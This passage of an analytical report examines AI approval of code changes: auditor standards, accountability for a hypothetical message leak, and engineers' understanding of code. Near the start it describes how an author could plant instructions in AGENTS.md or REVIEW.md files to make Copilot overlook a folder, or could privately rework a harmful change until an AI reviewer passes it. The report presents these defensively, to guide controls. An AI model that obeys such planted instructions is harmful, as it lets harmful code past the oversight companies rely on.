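AI approval may also stop an employee from acting alone, depending on who controls the AI's rules. An engineer who can tell the AI reviewer what to ignore can effectively approve their own changes.

Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, according to GitHub's documentation, so a pull request can alter the instructions for its own review. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, and it is harmless while Copilot only comments. Once Copilot can approve, an author could add a line telling it to overlook a certain folder. Administrators can limit which file paths Copilot's approvals count for, and excluding the instruction files from those paths should send such a change to a person. But Copilot reads instructions from several places, including files named AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and REVIEW.md,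 and administrators have to exclude all of them.

A dishonest engineer might also test a harmful change on the AI reviewer before submitting it. Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, uses an AI approver called Diff Vader. North (2026) explains in *Review is the bottleneck now* that engineers can run the same reviewers on their own computers in about two minutes before they submit anything. That catches honest mistakes early, but it also lets someone rework a harmful change in private until it passes, whereas a colleague who saw ten versions would probably become suspicious. If the AI reviewer would miss one in ten ways of hiding the harm, an engineer who tried ten ways would have a 65% chance of finding one that it misses.

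Fixed rules are harder to get around this way. At Rewind, ordinary code makes the final decision instead of a model, and a change to authentication, secrets or encryption goes to a person no matter how often the author rewrites it.

Rewind also requires a human to merge an agent's pull request. North calls this separation of duties, and it does stop an AI from writing and releasing a change by itself. But the human can apparently be the engineer who gave the agent the task, in which case one employee has still changed the product with only AI checking the work. GitHub has a stricter rule for repositories that require approvals. It doesn't count approval from the person who asked Copilot to write the pull request, so someone else must approve it. Before turning on AI approval, a company should find out whether Copilot's own approval would meet that requirement.

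### What the law and the audit standards require

Reddit is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so it must comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron's. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting every year, meaning the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Sections 302 and 906 require the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the company's reports.

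None of these sections mentions code review or specifies who must approve a software change. Auditors still examine how a company controls changes to programs that calculate revenue, because an unauthorized edit could falsify the accounts. They are unlikely to be concerned with a button label on a discussion page. Meta explicitly excludes from RADAR any code that falls under financial reporting law.

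Reddit's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for 2025, includes the certifications under Sections 302 and 906. KPMG's *Consent of Independent Registered Public Accounting Firm* (2026) confirms that KPMG reported on both Reddit's accounts and the effectiveness of its internal controls. KPMG dated that report February 5, 2026, nine months before Reddit's decision, so the report for 2026 is the first that could cover AI approval. These documents establish Reddit's obligations, but they don't show how it controls changes to its financial systems.

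SOC 2 is a voluntary standard from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. A company that handles customers' data hires an auditor to examine its controls, and customers often ask for the auditor's report before they buy. The criterion on changes, CC8.1, is that a company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to meet its objectives, according to the text in KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Academy*.

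The AICPA supplements each criterion with points of focus, which describe what a good control usually includes. Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes* reproduces the one on approval: "A process is in place to approve system changes prior to implementation." That wording doesn't mention a person. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) also lets management adapt the points of focus and doesn't require a company to address each one. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) repeats that their relevance depends on the circumstances.

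Auditors may still expect the approver to be independent. In *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, Wolf & Company interprets the 2022 revision to mean that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. An AI approver could meet that condition if the change's author can't control the AI. Neither the text of Sarbanes-Oxley nor that of SOC 2 requires a human to approve every change, but a company has to show an auditor that its control works, and the auditor may find an AI approver unconvincing.

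Practitioners disagree about whether a second person must approve a change. One reader told PostHog that SOC 2 requires at least two humans to be involved in delivering code. Qodo's *SOC 2 and ISO compliance for code review* says that no universal rule requires two human approvals. Qodo sells AI review, so it benefits from that answer. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK asked other users of the compliance software Vanta whether anyone had passed an audit with AI as the only approver. RK also asked how to stop Vanta's automatic test from flagging every such merge as a failure.

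Much of the disagreement probably comes from companies' own policies. Auditors test whether a company follows its own policy. Writing about teams that code in pairs, a4al6a argues in *Four Eyes Without Pull Requests* that an auditor has no benchmark without a written policy. If the policy requires a second engineer to approve every change, a single AI approval breaks it, even though SOC 2 would have allowed the company to write a different policy. The reader who insisted on two humans may therefore be describing a rule that many companies set for themselves, not one that SOC 2 requires.

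It isn't clear that SOC 2 applies to Reddit. In its annual report for 2024, Reddit says it considers SOC 2 reports when it vets suppliers, but that doesn't mean Reddit has one itself. Board Cybersecurity's *Reddit, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2025) reproduces part of the annual report. The Art of Service's *Reddit, Inc* lists two Reddit filings that mention SOC 2, the later one from February 2026.

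### How three companies answer their auditors

Intercom brought in its auditor, Schellman, before it expanded AI approval. The company labels every change that AI approved and records the review comments, the decision, the test results and the merge. It argues that an auditor gets the same evidence whether a human or an AI approved the change. Intercom worked with Schellman to confirm that this process satisfies SOC 2 and several other standards, but it hasn't published Schellman's conclusions. Even with the same evidence, an AI reviewer may be less independent than a human one, depending on who can change its instructions.

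When a reader asked how PostHog handles SOC 2, the company pointed to its deny-list. The deny-list protects sensitive subjects, but it doesn't explain why an auditor should accept an AI's approval for everything else. PostHog does require an approval on every pull request, so in that sense no change bypasses the control.

PostHog's *Soc2* says the company has passed a Type II audit, which tests whether controls worked over a period of time. The report it cites covers a period ending May 31, 2025. PostHog published its figures for StampHog more than a year later, in July 2026, so the audit may provide little evidence about whether an auditor accepted the practice.

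North answers this question in the most detail. Before Diff Vader approved anything, Rewind involved its compliance lead and prepared two documents. One matches each relevant control to the mechanism that satisfies it and the evidence an auditor can request. The other assesses 13 ways the system could fail, including a malicious pull request, stolen credentials, a model upgrade that makes the reviewer worse, and tampering with the policy.

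Rewind rated all 13 risks as low or minimal after accounting for its safeguards. It accepted in writing the risks with severe consequences, and it reviews the system every quarter. But these are the company's own ratings, and North doesn't report that an outside auditor has accepted them. When North wrote, the system had run for one week without power to approve and one week with it. Rewind had linked no reverts or incidents to the system's approvals, but that record is too short to support a low rating for rare, severe failures.

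### Controls in the repository

A written policy works only if the repository's settings enforce it. These are the main settings and procedures, with the ways they can fail:

| Control | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | Block a merge until a change has enough approvals | An AI approval may be enough by itself |
| Code owners | Require named people to approve changes to listed files | Nobody listed the file that mattered |
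| Separate identity for the AI | Shows that an AI approved the change | Somebody steals the account's credentials |
| Protected policy file | Requires a person to approve changes to the AI's rules | The AI also takes instructions from unprotected files |
| Log of reasons | Records what the AI found and why it approved | It can't record a fault the AI missed |
| Withdrawal after new commits | Cancels an approval when the code changes | The next review ignores the new lines |
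| Fast revert | Restores the old code | It can't undo harm that has already happened |

GitHub's current documentation describes Copilot's approvals as a preview that may change. If administrators have turned them on, these approvals count towards the required total, so a repository that requires one approval could merge a change that no second person has seen. A repository that requires two would still need a person's approval, unless another AI tool can supply the second.

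GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when the author adds commits, as it would a human reviewer's, and somebody can then request a new review. The scope of that review matters just as much. By default, Diff Vader checks only whether the author has resolved its earlier findings, which makes a repeat review about ten times cheaper and prevents endless rounds of comments. North reasons that most new commits only fix those findings. That is sensible for honest authors, but a dishonest one could add something harmful along with a fix. A company could guard against this by rerunning the fixed rules on the whole change and having the AI reviewer read every new line.

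Rewind stores its policy in a file with designated code owners. A human must always approve changes to the rules about who may approve future changes, and Diff Vader can't edit its own instructions. Without that protection, an engineer could submit a harmless-looking edit that widens the AI's powers, get the AI to approve it, and then use those powers for something else.

Logs matter most after a failure. Voss points out that a careful review, a hurried click and an automatic rule can all leave the same "approved" mark in a repository's history. Voss argues that automatic merges should stay recognizable as automatic, because an engineer investigating an outage would otherwise assume that a colleague had understood the change. Rewind's records also link incidents to the pull requests behind them, so investigators can see whether Diff Vader approved the change and on what grounds.

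### Who answers when private messages leak?

Suppose an engineer at a discussion site asks a coding agent to make the message inbox load faster. The agent's change saves a copy of each inbox page so that the server doesn't have to rebuild it, but it doesn't label the copy with the user it belongs to. The risk classifier rates the change as routine because it touches no login code. The tests pass because they use only one account, and the AI reviewer finds nothing wrong. The change is merged, and some users start to see other people's messages. An hour after the merge, a user reports the leak.

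Intercom would hold the engineer accountable. It expects whoever ships a change to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back, even if AI approved it. Rewind also treats the person who merges an agent's change as accountable for it. This gives someone a clear duty to act, which matters when messages are leaking. But an engineer watching the usual measurements might see only that pages load faster. They may not have known how the site labels saved pages, and the company's rules didn't require them to ask anyone who did. If engineers expect to take all the blame for such faults, they have good reason to request a human review every time, and the review queue will return.

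Voss would hold whoever approved the change answerable for it, whatever produced the code. Here, no person approved it. A company that adopts this rule along with AI approval has to decide who answers in the AI's place, and the natural candidate is whoever gave the AI the power to approve.

The team that owns the messaging code could also be held responsible. It knows that inboxes are private and maintains the tests, and a test with two accounts would have caught the leak. It will also have to do most of the repair. But the team never saw the change, so blaming it is fair only if it could have required its own approval for the inbox files and chose not to. Responsibility is less clear if the fault was in shared code for saving pages, which a different team may own.

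The strongest case is against whoever set the policy. The engineer followed the rules, and those rules let a change to private messages bypass everyone likely to object. Only the policy's owner can prevent similar changes across every team. The owner can fairly reply that no policy prevents every fault, and that one leak doesn't prove the policy wrong if the policy frees reviewers to catch worse problems elsewhere. That defense would be good for a misspelled label, but it is weak here because the harm from exposing private messages was foreseeable, and the classifier checked for login code but not for private data, an obvious omission.

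If the AI reviewer had warned about the label and the engineer had dismissed the warning, the engineer would bear most of the blame. If the policy's owner had asked every team to list its sensitive files and the messaging team had forgotten to list the inbox, much of the blame would shift to that team. A company can settle questions of blame in advance by naming an owner for the policy and recording which risks that person accepted, as Rewind did.

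Reverting the change would stop the leak but wouldn't undo any disclosure that had already happened. The company would also need records of which pages it had sent to whom, to notify the people affected. The company itself would have to answer to those users, however it divided the blame among its staff.

According to Reddit's annual report for 2024, as shown by Board Cybersecurity, a team under the chief information security officer has primary responsibility for the company's cybersecurity risk program, and the board's audit committee oversees the program. That description doesn't identify who is responsible for the rules for AI approval, which Reddit introduced almost two years later.

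## What happens to engineers' work and their knowledge of the code?

Engineers learn about the code when they review a colleague's pull request. Newcomers learn from the comments how the product works, and the team discovers disagreements about how to build it. A company that lets AI approve routine changes can lose some of this learning and discussion even if the number of bugs reaching users doesn't rise.

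In 2013, long before coding agents existed, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft. People there said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews were less about defects than people expected. They also spread knowledge, kept engineers aware of one another's work and produced alternative solutions.

Addy Osmani, who later co-wrote Anthropic's account of its review process, thinks much of this was accidental. He argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that review kept pace because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it, and that teams learned how their systems fitted together as a side effect of reviewing.

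In December 2025 Edward Yang, a PyTorch developer, argued in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* that review within a team should mainly keep people in agreement. His example is the overly defensive code that language models tend to write, such as a check that a value is a number when the rest of the system already guarantees it. Yang could get such checks removed by sending his comments straight to the model, but he wants to reach the person directing it, who may not have read the code or may not know about the guarantee. Once they agree, that person can have the model fix similar problems without involving Yang.

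If Yang is right, AI approval does little harm when engineers already agree and more when they don't. An unnecessary check in the code rarely breaks anything, so a change that adds one could easily count as routine. @IT reports that the Claude Code team's AI reviewer leaves out findings about only style or tidiness. That spares engineers some trivial comments, but two engineers could disagree about defensive code for months without finding out.

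### How well do engineers understand AI-written code?

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 completed the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports these results:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
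| Their organization relies on coding agents to review code those agents wrote | 47% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in software delivery | 45% |
| Developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges | 82% |
| They understand the intent of AI-written code but not every detail | 58% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider system | 18% |

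The 26% covers only people who were very confident, so some of the others may still understand the code. Respondents also judged their own understanding and may have misjudged it. CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe their reviewers can't cope.

Still, judging by the 82% and the 58%, human review now seems to spread less knowledge than its continued use implies. A reviewer who understands only what a change is for hasn't learned how it works. Replacing that reviewer with AI therefore loses less knowledge than it would have when people read more closely, but any loss matters more when a company's engineers already understand less of the code.

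CodeRabbit itself ships most of its low-risk changes without human review. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must then get human review until their record improves. The rule makes sense for safety, but it makes human review a penalty, which could discourage engineers from asking for it when they want to learn something.

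Even when people review an agent's code, often only one person reads it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer reviewed the agent's code, made any fixes and merged it. Developers merged these at almost the same rate as pull requests that several people worked on (81.2% and 80.3%). But merge rates don't show whether anyone else could maintain the code later. Small open-source teams relied most on a single reviewer, so the pattern may be weaker at a company of Reddit's size.

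The number of people who know a piece of code matters most when somebody leaves. Suppose each engineer has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. If an author and a reviewer both understand a feature, the company has a 1% chance of losing both of them that year, compared with a 10% chance of losing the only person who understands it if the author had no reviewer. If the author had an agent write the feature and only skimmed the result, nobody at the company understood it to begin with.

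### Does anyone need to understand the whole codebase?

Nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete picture of how the product's parts fit together, and the team believes that nobody needs one. According to @IT, engineers who want to understand a part of the code ask Claude to write an explanation, which takes a few minutes. The team says the explanation accurately reflects the code at that moment. Team members also mostly work in open channels, where anyone can see what a colleague is building and join the discussion.

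There is a good case for this approach, because people's memories and documentation go out of date, while Claude can write a new explanation whenever somebody needs one. Long before AI, companies were also running software that nobody fully understood. Playtech's *Anthropic avertizează asupra unei noi probleme provocate de AI* gives the example of banks, where some systems depend on programming languages that new engineers no longer learn. The share of Claude Code changes that needed reverting also fell while the team worked this way.

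That fall is only indirect evidence. Osmani, Lunt and Wang say the team tracks human approvals, human comments and the time changes spend waiting for a person, and watches reverts and incidents for signs of trouble. None of these metrics measures whether an engineer could diagnose an unfamiliar fault or redesign a component. A team could lose those abilities long before its revert rate rose.

In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, the anonymous commentator claudenews (2026) responds to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The commentator agrees that teams can usually manage without a complete picture of the code but doubts that nobody needs one. Because Claude both writes and explains the code, the commentator also asks how the team would notice if it were confidently wrong.

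*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) offers some evidence that this could happen. The blogger has a model from another company review changes after Claude has reviewed them. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug. The bugs included a refund that the software counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

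paddo calls these results a signal rather than a benchmark. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. There was also no comparison group in which Claude reviewed the same changes again. The Claude Code team's own experience suggests that a repeat reading by the same model would have found some of the bugs. The results also concern finding bugs rather than explaining code, but a model that misses a double refund in review could miss it in an explanation too.

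Even an accurate explanation may leave out why the code is the way it is. Osmani points out that an agent's reasoning usually disappears once it has produced the diff. Suppose an agent considers a faster way to load comments and rejects it because it would break an old version of the mobile app. Six months later, another agent can correctly explain how the slower code works without knowing why it was chosen. An engineer may then switch to the faster method and break the app. Osmani suggests having the agent write down its goal and the options it ruled out, and attaching that record to the pull request. This takes little effort and would also help reviewers.

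Engineers also have to notice when an explanation is wrong. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested this kind of judgment in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles designed to mislead intuition. Clubic's *Un ingénieur de Claude Code alerte sur les compétences* reports that, compared with people working alone, those with an AI assistant scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. On those figures, an assistant raises the average score if it is right more than 37.5% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time would raise it by 23 points. So asking Claude usually helps, but people do worse with it than alone when it is wrong, which is when they most need their own understanding. The effect may be smaller at work, because code differs from puzzles and engineers can run tests.

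In March 2026, Osmani himself warned of "comprehension debt", which builds up when AI produces code faster than people can understand it. More recently, according to TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*, he described engineers who skim a little more each time until somebody asks about a line and they can't explain it, even with their agent's help. He recommends writing some code without an agent every week.

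These warnings are compatible with the team's claim if each engineer still understands the parts they are responsible for. This narrower claim is much easier to defend than the claim that explanations on demand are enough. A company can do without a person who knows everything if every important part has somebody who can recognize a bad explanation. For example, an explanation of the Kubernetes upgrade that led to Reddit's March 2023 outage would have helped only if it covered the old network configuration, and an engineer who didn't know about that configuration would have had no reason to ask.

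### What do people learn from routine changes?

Engineers should lose less knowledge of the code when AI approves only routine changes. At Vercel, people had been approving over half of all pull requests without a comment, so those authors learned little from review except that their change was acceptable. Reviewers who approved in under five minutes probably didn't learn much either.

Handing these reviews to AI could even help engineers learn more from one another. Bates says that straightforward pull requests had been taking up reviewers' time while complex changes to the design got less scrutiny than they needed. An hour discussing one of those changes probably teaches both engineers more than an hour approving stylesheet edits.

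A low-risk change can still contain a lot that colleagues should know. Work behind a switched-off feature flag can count as low-risk even when it makes up most of a new feature. Fixing a typo like "Sumbit" also counts as low-risk, but colleagues have almost nothing to learn from it. To protect shared knowledge, a company would have to consider how much new behavior a change adds as well as how much damage it could do.

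Beginners may lose more than experienced engineers. Their first tasks are often small, and a comment on a small change is easy to understand and act on. If a new engineer corrects "Sumbit" and a colleague replies that the settings page has the same misspelling, the engineer learns that the site stores the label in two places. An AI reviewer could post the same comment within minutes and answer any number of follow-up questions, but it is less likely to have information about the team's plan to delete the settings page next month, or about which colleague to ask.

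Large changes, on the other hand, teach design, which small ones seldom do. None of the companies described so far has published figures on what newcomers learn from either kind, so there is no good evidence that small changes teach them most. But a company could easily reduce the risk to newcomers' learning by sending all of a new engineer's changes to a person for the first few months, including the low-risk ones. Meta and PyTorch already restrict AI approval of human-written changes to authors with certain roles or rights, although they do this for safety rather than teaching. Newcomers could also read a few AI-approved changes each week after the merge, which would not delay the changes.

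Teams can also share knowledge before anyone writes code. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen puts the effort into detailed plans that agents follow for hours. Colleagues could learn a lot from discussing such plans, but Chen works alone, without a decade-old system to maintain. Colleagues also couldn't tell from a plan where the agent had departed from it.

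*Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (Deitke, 2026) describes how Duolingo, the language-learning company, held workshops on using AI and also used a bot to assess the risk of pull requests. The time to merge fell from 18 hours to 12 without an increase in defects. However, the workshops taught engineers about AI, which doesn't replace learning how Duolingo's own code works.

More of the people who write code may now need that kind of teaching. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says the company's product managers now code a lot. The company still wants human experts to review legal risk, security-sensitive code and questions of product taste. A product manager's small wording change would probably never reach those experts, so the product manager would learn little about the surrounding code from review.

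### Hiring at Reddit

In a March 2026 podcast interview, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, called code review the company's bottleneck and said Reddit would "go heavy" on hiring new graduates. Shibu (2026) reports in *Reddit CEO Says He Plans to ‘Go Heavy’ Hiring Recent Grads* that he considers them "AI native" because they learned to program with AI and, unlike older engineers, aren't attached to writing code by hand. If AI made engineers more productive, he said, "We'll just build more stuff." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030.

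AI approval could support Huffman's plan, because each new graduate would add less to the review queue. But coding agents are good at the small, well-defined tasks that companies have usually given to beginners, so they could leave Reddit with less work for graduates to start on.

Huffman's argument is also about how well graduates work with AI, which is different from how well they know Reddit's code. ezyang expects that junior engineers who read code well, communicate clearly and understand the big picture will become very valuable, even if they aren't especially good at writing code. A reader of the blog post replied that good taste in code comes only from painful experience. If Reddit hires many graduates and AI approves most of their early work, they will get less feedback from colleagues when they have the most to learn. Reddit could avoid this by having reviewers use some of their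 saved time for mentoring, but it hasn't said publicly what it will do with that time.

It is unclear whether Reddit has followed through on the hiring plan, because no headcount figure from after the interview has surfaced. No known source links the November decision to hiring or job cuts, or gives a Reddit engineer's first-hand account of working with AI approval.

A lower engineering headcount at Reddit in 2027 wouldn't by itself show that AI approval had replaced anyone, because the company might hire fewer engineers after losing traffic. Visits from search engines were falling, and Reddit warned that its daily users could decline by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter of 2026 if the trend continued. Reddit can still afford to hire. Its revenue in the third quarter was $895 million, up 53% from a year earlier, and its net income rose from $163 million to $283 million,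 according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit's Estimated Visits Fell 13% in October*.
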